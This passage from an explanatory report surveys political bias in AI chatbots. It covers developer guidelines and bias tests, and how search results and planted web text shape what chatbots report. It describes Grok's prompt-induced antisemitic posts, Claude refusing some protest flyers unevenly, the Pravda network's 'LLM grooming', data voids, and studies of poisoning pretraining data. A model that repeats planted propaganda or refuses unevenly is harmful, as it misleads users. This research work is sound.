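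In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X and praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It said the underlying language model was not at fault and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering contested questions, and xAI changed its instructions again.

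In these incidents, the behaviour appeared and disappeared so quickly that the training corpus is an unlikely cause, although they were not controlled experiments and outsiders have to rely largely on xAI's account of them. They also show that such interventions can be imprecise, since an instruction about tone can change what a chatbot asserts. None of them seems to have moved Grok's politics to the right overall, since it was rated the most left-leaning major model in Hall's later round of ratings.

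### Reward models trained on true statements

A developer who rewards only truth in order to avoid politics may still introduce a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and found that the models usually came to prefer left-leaning political statements as well.

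To measure this, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. They first scored the statements with three reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model showed the largest gap, but the models also differed in their training.

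Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models on four collections of true and false statements. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, FEVER contains claims about people, places and things drawn from Wikipedia, and SciQ contains science questions. They had language models write the fourth, a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean usually grew with model size.

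The lean varied by topic. The table gives the estimated gap in score between right-leaning and left-leaning statements. Each figure is the sum of the topic's coefficient and the coefficient for political leaning in Fulay and colleagues' regression. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

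| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Openly political statements in the collections of facts can't explain much of the lean, because the researchers removed the ones they found before training the models. They searched the collections with political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other collections had political content, including 35 items about climate change in SciQ. A subtler bias in the choice of facts is harder to rule out.

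Style might also connect truth with politics. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used words such as "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it leaned much as the Pythia models did, so style is a likely explanation there. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models. However, a larger model could respond to a tone that short word sequences don't capture. GPT-3.5 also wrote all the political statements and may have made one side's sound more like facts.

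The most contentious explanation is that some left-leaning positions fit the facts better. This is plausible for climate change, where one side of American politics more often disputes well-established science. But if it were the main cause, the models trained on truth should lean left most strongly on climate change. They leaned left much more strongly on labour unions, where the parties disagree largely about interests and values. They also preferred right-leaning statements about the death penalty, which is mainly a moral question. Differences in factual accuracy may therefore contribute to the lean on some topics, but they don't explain the overall pattern. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to separate political statements that make checkable claims from those that express values, then see whether the lean followed accuracy.

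The lean may instead come from pretraining. Joshi and colleagues suggested that models learn to recognise which kinds of writer tend to be truthful. If the reference works and science writing in Pythia's corpus tend to appear alongside left-leaning views, training a model to prefer true statements could also make it prefer those views. This would help explain why larger models, which learn more from their corpus, usually leaned further left, but it doesn't explain the results on taxation and the death penalty.

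Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more bias than training for other goals. Training the same models to prefer false statements, or something unrelated such as shorter ones, would help to test this. If the models still leaned left, truth would not be the cause. The study also covered only reward models, not assistants trained with them.

### One question, five standards

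Even a reward model that recognised truth perfectly would not settle how a chatbot should answer a political question. Whether the government should tax carbon emissions, for example, depends on whether emissions warm the planet, how much a tax would reduce them, and whether the benefit is worth the cost to those who pay. The evidence on the first point is overwhelming, and economists can study the second, but the third is partly a value judgement. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30 per cent of people in a country doubt that emissions cause warming, that 60 per cent oppose the tax, and that a chatbot has 300 words for its answer.

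In a 300-word answer about a carbon tax, giving each side equal space would mean 150 words for the tax and 150 against. This is reasonable for the question of who should pay. On whether emissions warm the planet, it produces false balance because it presents a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if the evidence for them were similar. Somebody also has to decide what the sides are, and people who would rather ban coal than tax it might get no space at all.

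If the chatbot allocated space by public opinion instead, opponents of the tax would get 180 words. On the science of warming, it would devote 30 per cent of its explanation to a mistaken view, and that share would vary by country even though the physics is the same everywhere. Following public opinion makes more sense for values, because it reflects what people disagree about. But it also gives the most space to views that are already dominant, which worries critics who draw on Gramsci.

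Giving each view space in proportion to the expert evidence for it avoids false balance about the science, but works less well for the rest of the question. An economist can estimate what the tax would cost a rural family but has no special authority on whether that is fair. The standard also depends on who counts as an expert. In the Sandrel case, a government could cite its own inquiry as expert evidence.

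Another approach is to test whether an assistant helps opposing sides equally well. For example, one user might ask for an essay in favour of a carbon tax and another for an essay against it. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide which side is right. However, an assistant could pass by arguing equally skilfully that emissions warm the planet and that they don't. It could also write both essays well and still recommend the tax whenever someone asked for its view.

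The assistant could refuse to take a side. Refusing leaves the value judgement to the user, but when the question is whether emissions cause warming, it withholds an answer that the evidence supports. Refusals can also be uneven, as when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump but not against Xi Jinping.

No single standard works for every part of the carbon tax question. A critique in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the 2024 version of OpenAI's guidelines, argues that presenting "both sides" is not good enough when the stakes are high. It proposes that models explicitly separate factual claims from value judgements. A chatbot could then follow the evidence on warming and explain the main moral positions on who should pay. This is probably the best approach, but facts and values can't always be cleanly separated. An estimate of the harm done by emissions, for instance,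 depends partly on how much weight it gives to people not yet born.

It would not necessarily remove a slanted framing either. An answer about Sandrel could give the governor's defenders and critics equal space, report both death tolls and still say throughout that the troops "restored order".

### OpenAI's guidelines and bias test

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions and generally to avoid taking a stance on moral ones. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so the model should plainly state that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

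What people accept can differ from what the evidence supports, as it does for the 30 per cent who doubt that emissions cause warming, and the guidelines don't specify whose acceptance counts. Their sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy comes closest to giving both sides equal space, with 54 words for and 64 against. The guidelines reject "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. They also treat refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

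The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, keeps objectivity as the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear. This restriction addresses the danger Tam describes of a model tailoring its politics to the user. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document.

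In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, on an earlier version, doubts that a model can supply "important context" without becoming part of the controversy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues in its defence that it would have too much power if its models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own idea of what is good for society. It says it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

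OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that the company built to check its models. The test covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, written from different political positions. For example, a neutral question on border policy is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. One version written from an angry conservative's point of view includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

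A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political views, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI found little or no bias in its models' answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in their answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst reported score was 0.138. OpenAI's reference answers also scored above zero.

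OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, and most requests have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 per cent of political responses. The test excluded web search and covered only answers in American English, so it can't show whether answers in other languages are slanted.

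In the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The company defines five symptoms of it, but most concern how the assistant treats the user or presents itself, and none directly measures accuracy. The item on one-sided coverage comes closest to a standard of balance, but it leaves the grader to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is often what people disagree about.

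The test also has strengths. It uses open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, and it separates the symptoms, which shows developers what to fix. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* adds that the company has sought feedback from users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. The test's results are compatible with The Washington Post's finding that an OpenAI model gave mostly left-leaning arguments, because the Post tested a later model and limited answers to 30 words.

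### Anthropic's swapped requests

Anthropic's main test, published in November 2025, pairs requests on the same subject from opposing points of view, such as one to argue that the Democrats' health policy is better and one to argue that the Republicans' is. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

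The test separately records how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. Anthropic reported these results for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

The first four are too close to rank. Anthropic also tested Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. This may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, although Gemini still had the highest score.

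Anthropic's use of its own model as the grader might have favoured its products, so the company repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs, compared with 85 per cent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This makes a bias towards Claude less likely, but it doesn't show that the models are better judges than people, since models trained on similar text may share blind spots. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others can run the test.

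Unlike the stance tests described earlier, swapping the sides measures whether a model helps both sides equally when asked. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, so it helped both about equally, but the score doesn't show what it would say to someone who simply asked for an answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but did so in only 46 per cent of its responses.

The standard can also penalize accuracy. Some of the paired requests are for research that supports a position. If there are fifty good studies for one position and three for the other, an accurate assistant will give unequal answers, and a grader looking for evidence of similar strength could mark it down. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this test doesn't measure accuracy. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, that very different measures might give quite different results,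 and that its test covers mainly American politics and single answers to short prompts.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government adopted its own standard on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order covering the language models that federal agencies buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, which is close to the standard of expert evidence.

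The neutrality principle depends largely on what the developer intended. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for such a judgement or can readily see it. A hidden instruction to protect a politician's reputation, like the one users found in Grok's prompt, would presumably break this rule. A left-wing lean that a model had absorbed from the web might not, because nobody put it there on purpose. A developer who trained the model to remove that lean would be making a deliberate political adjustment, and would have to argue that it was not ideological.

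The order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and another that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's guidelines from October 2025 include almost the same question, whether misgendering would be acceptable in that case, and give "Yes" as the right answer. The government and at least one major developer therefore agree about this extreme example, but that is weak evidence that they agree about harder ones. All the order's examples are complaints about left-wing bias, so the order would fail a test that swapped the political sides to check for equal treatment.

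Trump defended the order by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order's own justification is more measured. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology (Federal Register, 2025). A government department has good reason to want accurate answers from the software it pays for. But companies often sell the government much the same models they sell to everyone else, so a purchasing rule could affect what the public reads.

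The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies can lose contracts if their models don't fit an agency's definition of truth or neutrality. This risk depends heavily on how agencies apply the rules. The order told the White House budget office to write guidance that allowed for technical limitations, and it permitted exceptions for national security systems.

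The guidance, issued in December 2025, relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies are to write the two principles into their contracts and obtain documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, along with a way for users to report problem answers. Officials therefore have less opportunity to judge individual answers than the Brennan Center feared. The standard is also hard to enforce, because a model's description may not show why the model favours one side. The change in Llama's outlook suggests that the developer may not know either.

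## How search results and planted text change what a model reports

Web search lets a chatbot correct outdated knowledge and show users its sources, but it also exposes the chatbot to new text that nobody has vetted, even if the developer chose the training text carefully and rewarded balanced answers. TIME reported in 2025 that, according to NewsGuard, leading chatbots had become more likely to give false information about subjects in the news over the year in which they gained web search.

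### How documents reach the model

When a chatbot searches the web, software turns the user's question into a search query and copies passages from some of the results into the prompt. The passages don't alter the model itself, so a false page can affect answers within hours of going online and stop affecting them when the search engine drops it.

Claude searches the web with Brave and Gemini with Google, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google but has disclosed less about it. Crawler bans limit what chatbots can retrieve as well as what they are trained on. The memo cites a finding that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are mostly free to read.

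FDD put about 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to three chatbots and asked for sources. It found "state-aligned" media in 57 per cent of the answers. That figure depends heavily on counting Qatari-funded Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited 52 per cent of the time. A more telling finding is that they cited Pravda sites or the Russian state agency TASS for 20 per cent of neutral questions about Ukraine.

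Retrieved passages may contradict one another or what the model learned in training. Earlier research reviewed by Schuster and colleagues found that models favour passages that are relevant to the question, agree with their training or repeat what other passages claim. Models also favour text written by language models. They are more likely to keep to memorised answers on subjects that appear often in their training data, so a false web page about Paris should have less effect than one about a small port like Sandrel.

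### Which sources models prefer

Schuster and colleagues tested whether the source named on a document affects which claim a model reports. They used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and invented the facts and sources so that the models could not answer from training data. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or event, identical except for one detail such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account, then asked the model which detail was right. They presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour a particular position in the prompt.

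To measure the effect of the source, they compared the model's answers with and without attributions:

source preference = *P*(*A* | *C*′) − *P*(*A* | *C*)

Here *A* is the detail in one table, *C* is the prompt without sources and *C*′ is the same prompt with them. *P* is *A*'s share of the probability that the model gives to the two possible answers. In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.55 to the answer that 31 people died at Sandrel when neither table names a source. The probability rises to 0.70 when one table attributes the figure of 31 to a government archive and the other attributes 140 to a private individual. The preference for the archive is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to favour the number itself.

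On average across 7,440 pairs, all 13 models favoured claims with a named source over claims without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

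This ranking would often help a chatbot avoid rumours. On Sandrel, it would favour the official inquiry over a survivor's memoir, even if the memoir were more accurate. The researchers don't recommend a fixed ranking. They point out that private interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutional account.

A model's answers about which sources are credible do not reliably predict which ones it will favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when the tables conflicted. Most models also seldom chose "can't be answered" when the researchers offered that option, although the prompt didn't contain enough information to settle the conflict.

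### How repetition reverses the preference

Repetition easily overturned the models' preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues attributed one version of a detail to a government agency and a conflicting version to social media, then varied how often the social media version appeared. When two accounts each gave that version in a separate table, every model favoured it over the government's, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 percentage points. Showing one account's table twice shifted the preference by 30.0 points, although it added no new source. When both accounts were named above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's version.

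The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. Lopez-Paz would do the opposite, giving weight to agreement between independent sources. With these models, someone who publishes the same story on several websites could outweigh a better source, much as repeated text in a corpus can during training.

An instruction to consider the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. The researchers then tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept the original model as a teacher and trained a copy to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised

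loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, copy with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In both terms, the teacher's input contained each table only once. The first term kept the copy close to the original model's preferences, and the second penalised it for changing its answer when a table appeared twice.

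Combined with a prompt about credibility, this method greatly reduced the effect of repetition, though it also somewhat changed the model's original preferences. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, it cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for the government source without repetition fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5 per cent of its original size. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

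The remedy may work less well on real search results. The researchers used identical tables, which software could easily delete, but websites tend to reword what they copy. The models also had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, and both versions of each fact were equally plausible. A current chatbot that reasons about its sources might handle repetition better.

### Data voids

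Planted text is most likely to affect an answer when there is little else to retrieve. This happens in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that poor sources dominate what can be found. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship and ranked himself first. Less than a day later, Google's Gemini app, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, but Claude was not. The effect appeared so quickly that retrieval is a much more likely explanation than training, despite Schneier's title.

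The journalist's page had no competition because nobody else had any reason to write about the subject. A false story about a named village or an obscure official may also face no competing pages, because newspapers seldom report that an event didn't happen until a rumour about it has spread widely enough to debunk.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over planted text concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its main English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) concluded that the network was writing for AI systems instead of people, a tactic called "LLM grooming". It quoted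 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told a conference that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His speech shows that some propagandists have this aim, but NewsGuard does not identify him as one of the network's operators.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, such as the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network in Ukraine. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5 per cent and attributed it mostly to data voids. The same month, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of how often chatbots cited Russian state sources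 of any kind.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each with a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt | 13 yes-or-no questions | 15 neutral, biased or malicious questions, in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| What counted | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim | Citing a Russian state-attributed source |
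| Result | 33.6% | 5% | 18% |
| Links to the Pravda network | In 56 answers (12%) | In 34 answers (8%) | Two links in total |

The first two studies differ much more on how often the chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to Pravda sites. Part of the gap in false claims comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted answers that reported a claim but urged caution as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The prompts also differed. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the claim was true or tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. If its neutral prompts had produced false answers 5 per cent of the time, the others would have had to do so about 48 per cent of the time to give the same overall result. NewsGuard did not publish separate figures for each type of prompt, so nobody can check how much the rates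 differed.

But prompts can't be the whole explanation. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues used the same question and still found few false answers overall. They tested four chatbots, leaving out several that NewsGuard had included, such as Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot. They also ran their test on 22 April 2025, after NewsGuard had publicly debunked the claims, which may have partly filled the gap in reliable coverage.

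### Seeding or scarcity

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links should appear in answers to many kinds of question. They found none in the 96 answers to questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Almost all came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the other answers with links listed the sites among "conflicting reports".

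Citing a Pravda site and confirming its false claim were also largely separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but it never linked to the network. It might have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed, and the test can't show which.

The evidence that data voids matter is good, but it counts less against deliberate seeding than the researchers suggest. A chatbot may rely on a poor source because of a void, but that source may still exist because someone planted it. An article in Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets optimise their stories for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but say the Pravda network translates everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, which makes careful targeting unlikely. Bulk publishing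 could still fill many voids by accident, so an operator who understood this would have little need to target them.

Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones, such as a supposed journalist's request for examples of Ukrainian war crimes. Maristany de las Casas compares this to confirmation bias, but the search itself may explain much of it, because a query that contains an accusation will tend to return sites that make it. The language of the question had little effect, whereas Waight and colleagues found large differences between languages, which they attributed to training text. The results may differ because questions in Spanish and Italian mostly brought up Russian sources in English.

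### Larger tests in 2026

These audits all relied on a few questions chosen by the researchers. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) instead used software to generate questions from a large sample of Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The study put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Greene and Shapiro's article *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and that the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

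Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. Choosing questions that are likely to produce false answers seems a better explanation for NewsGuard's figure, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't by itself push it too high. No chatbot did best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

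Models still repeat planted claims in tests designed to find their weak points. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the think tank Demos, studied how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 per cent served the operation's aim, and another 30.9 per cent used its claims without flagging the source as illegitimate (Miller, *AI Manipulation*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, 52 per cent directly refuted the claims. The models cited the operation's material through 437 different links, so a single source could look like many. Similar repetition misled Schuster and colleagues' models.

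*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026, tested only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent.

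One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement and added that it had found no independent confirmation. This is arguably the best answer when only one side has published anything. Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had.

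GDI also blocked 191 Russian-aligned sites from Claude's searches, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims, in which case blocking a list of sites would do little to remove them.

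The low and high figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of questions. An ordinary question about the war usually brings up plenty of reliable reporting, but a question about an invented event may bring up none. To estimate how often users encounter such falsehoods, researchers would need to know how often people ask about these data voids. AI companies have that information, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies share it in aggregated form.

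### Partisan sites styled as local news

Planted text can be true, and it can come from domestic groups. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, political groups ran websites that looked like local newspapers. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions related to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and a chatbot told the user that a site was partisan in only one answer. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

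ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8 per cent of its answers and Grok in 29.2 per cent, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. The progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so this gap need not mean that the models favoured the left. As with the Pravda network, the volume of text may have mattered more than its political leaning.

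NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also built the questions around the sites it was looking for, which probably raised the rate well above what voters would see in ordinary use.

A separate investigation for NPR supports the basic finding. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that promoted Democrats in close races for the House of Representatives, while Google's products did not promote them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability,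 ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

Every statement in those stories could be accurate and the coverage would still be slanted, because a site that covers only one candidate will make that candidate's plans look more detailed than everyone else's. A user who clicked on the citation would find what looked like a local newspaper.

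### When planted text reaches training data

Blocking a site from search doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Waight and colleagues found scripted Chinese news in a training corpus, but no evidence that the government had intended it to end up there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether someone could do this deliberately. They concluded that text planted on the open web can survive crawling and filtering, and that even a small share of it in pretraining data can shift what a model favours.

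The effect shrank after post-training, and it shrank more in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. This is somewhat reassuring because the post-training contained nothing designed to counter the planted text. But all their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the result may not hold at that scale. They simulated the planting to avoid harming real websites, and did not examine whether any existing propaganda campaign has changed a commercial model in this way. The audits of the Pravda network can't show this either, because they tested chatbots that could search the web, and a false answer may have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved.

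## Whether different models give the same answers

A user who suspects a chatbot has repeated a planted claim can ask a second chatbot. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

Suppose someone asks one chatbot ten times how many people died at Sandrel. If it answers 31 every time, its answers lack variety. If ten chatbots from different companies each answer 31, the models agree with one another. Either can happen without the other. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), Claude Fable 5 chose gouda all eight times it was asked to name a cheese, although the usual answer among models was cheddar.

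What the models agree on also matters. Agreement on the age of the Earth reflects the evidence. But if they all give the wrong death toll for Sandrel, they share an error, and if they all write that troops "restored order", they share one side's framing. Much of the research on similarity uses requests with no wrong answer, such as asking for a metaphor. This research can show that models choose from a narrow range of answers, but not how often they share a mistake.

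### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-evaluation

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. To compare the answers, they used software that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Identical texts score 1 for similarity, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

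For 79 per cent of requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Some models used the same phrases. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, those answers came from about eight models on average.

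Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. They took answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, compared with 61.2 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Same-request pairs in that test were therefore two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs with different ideas, which is a real effect but much smaller than the original comparison implied.

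As their main example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute this. They found that 90.2 per cent of the 43 models' answers used a river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving, with the rest spread over many other comparisons. This corrects the claim that there were two groups, but it hardly suggests that the models' answers are varied. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models.

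Neither study has reliable data on how people would answer, which is the more serious gap. The river metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, and leave open whether there is one.

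### One-word answers from 105 models

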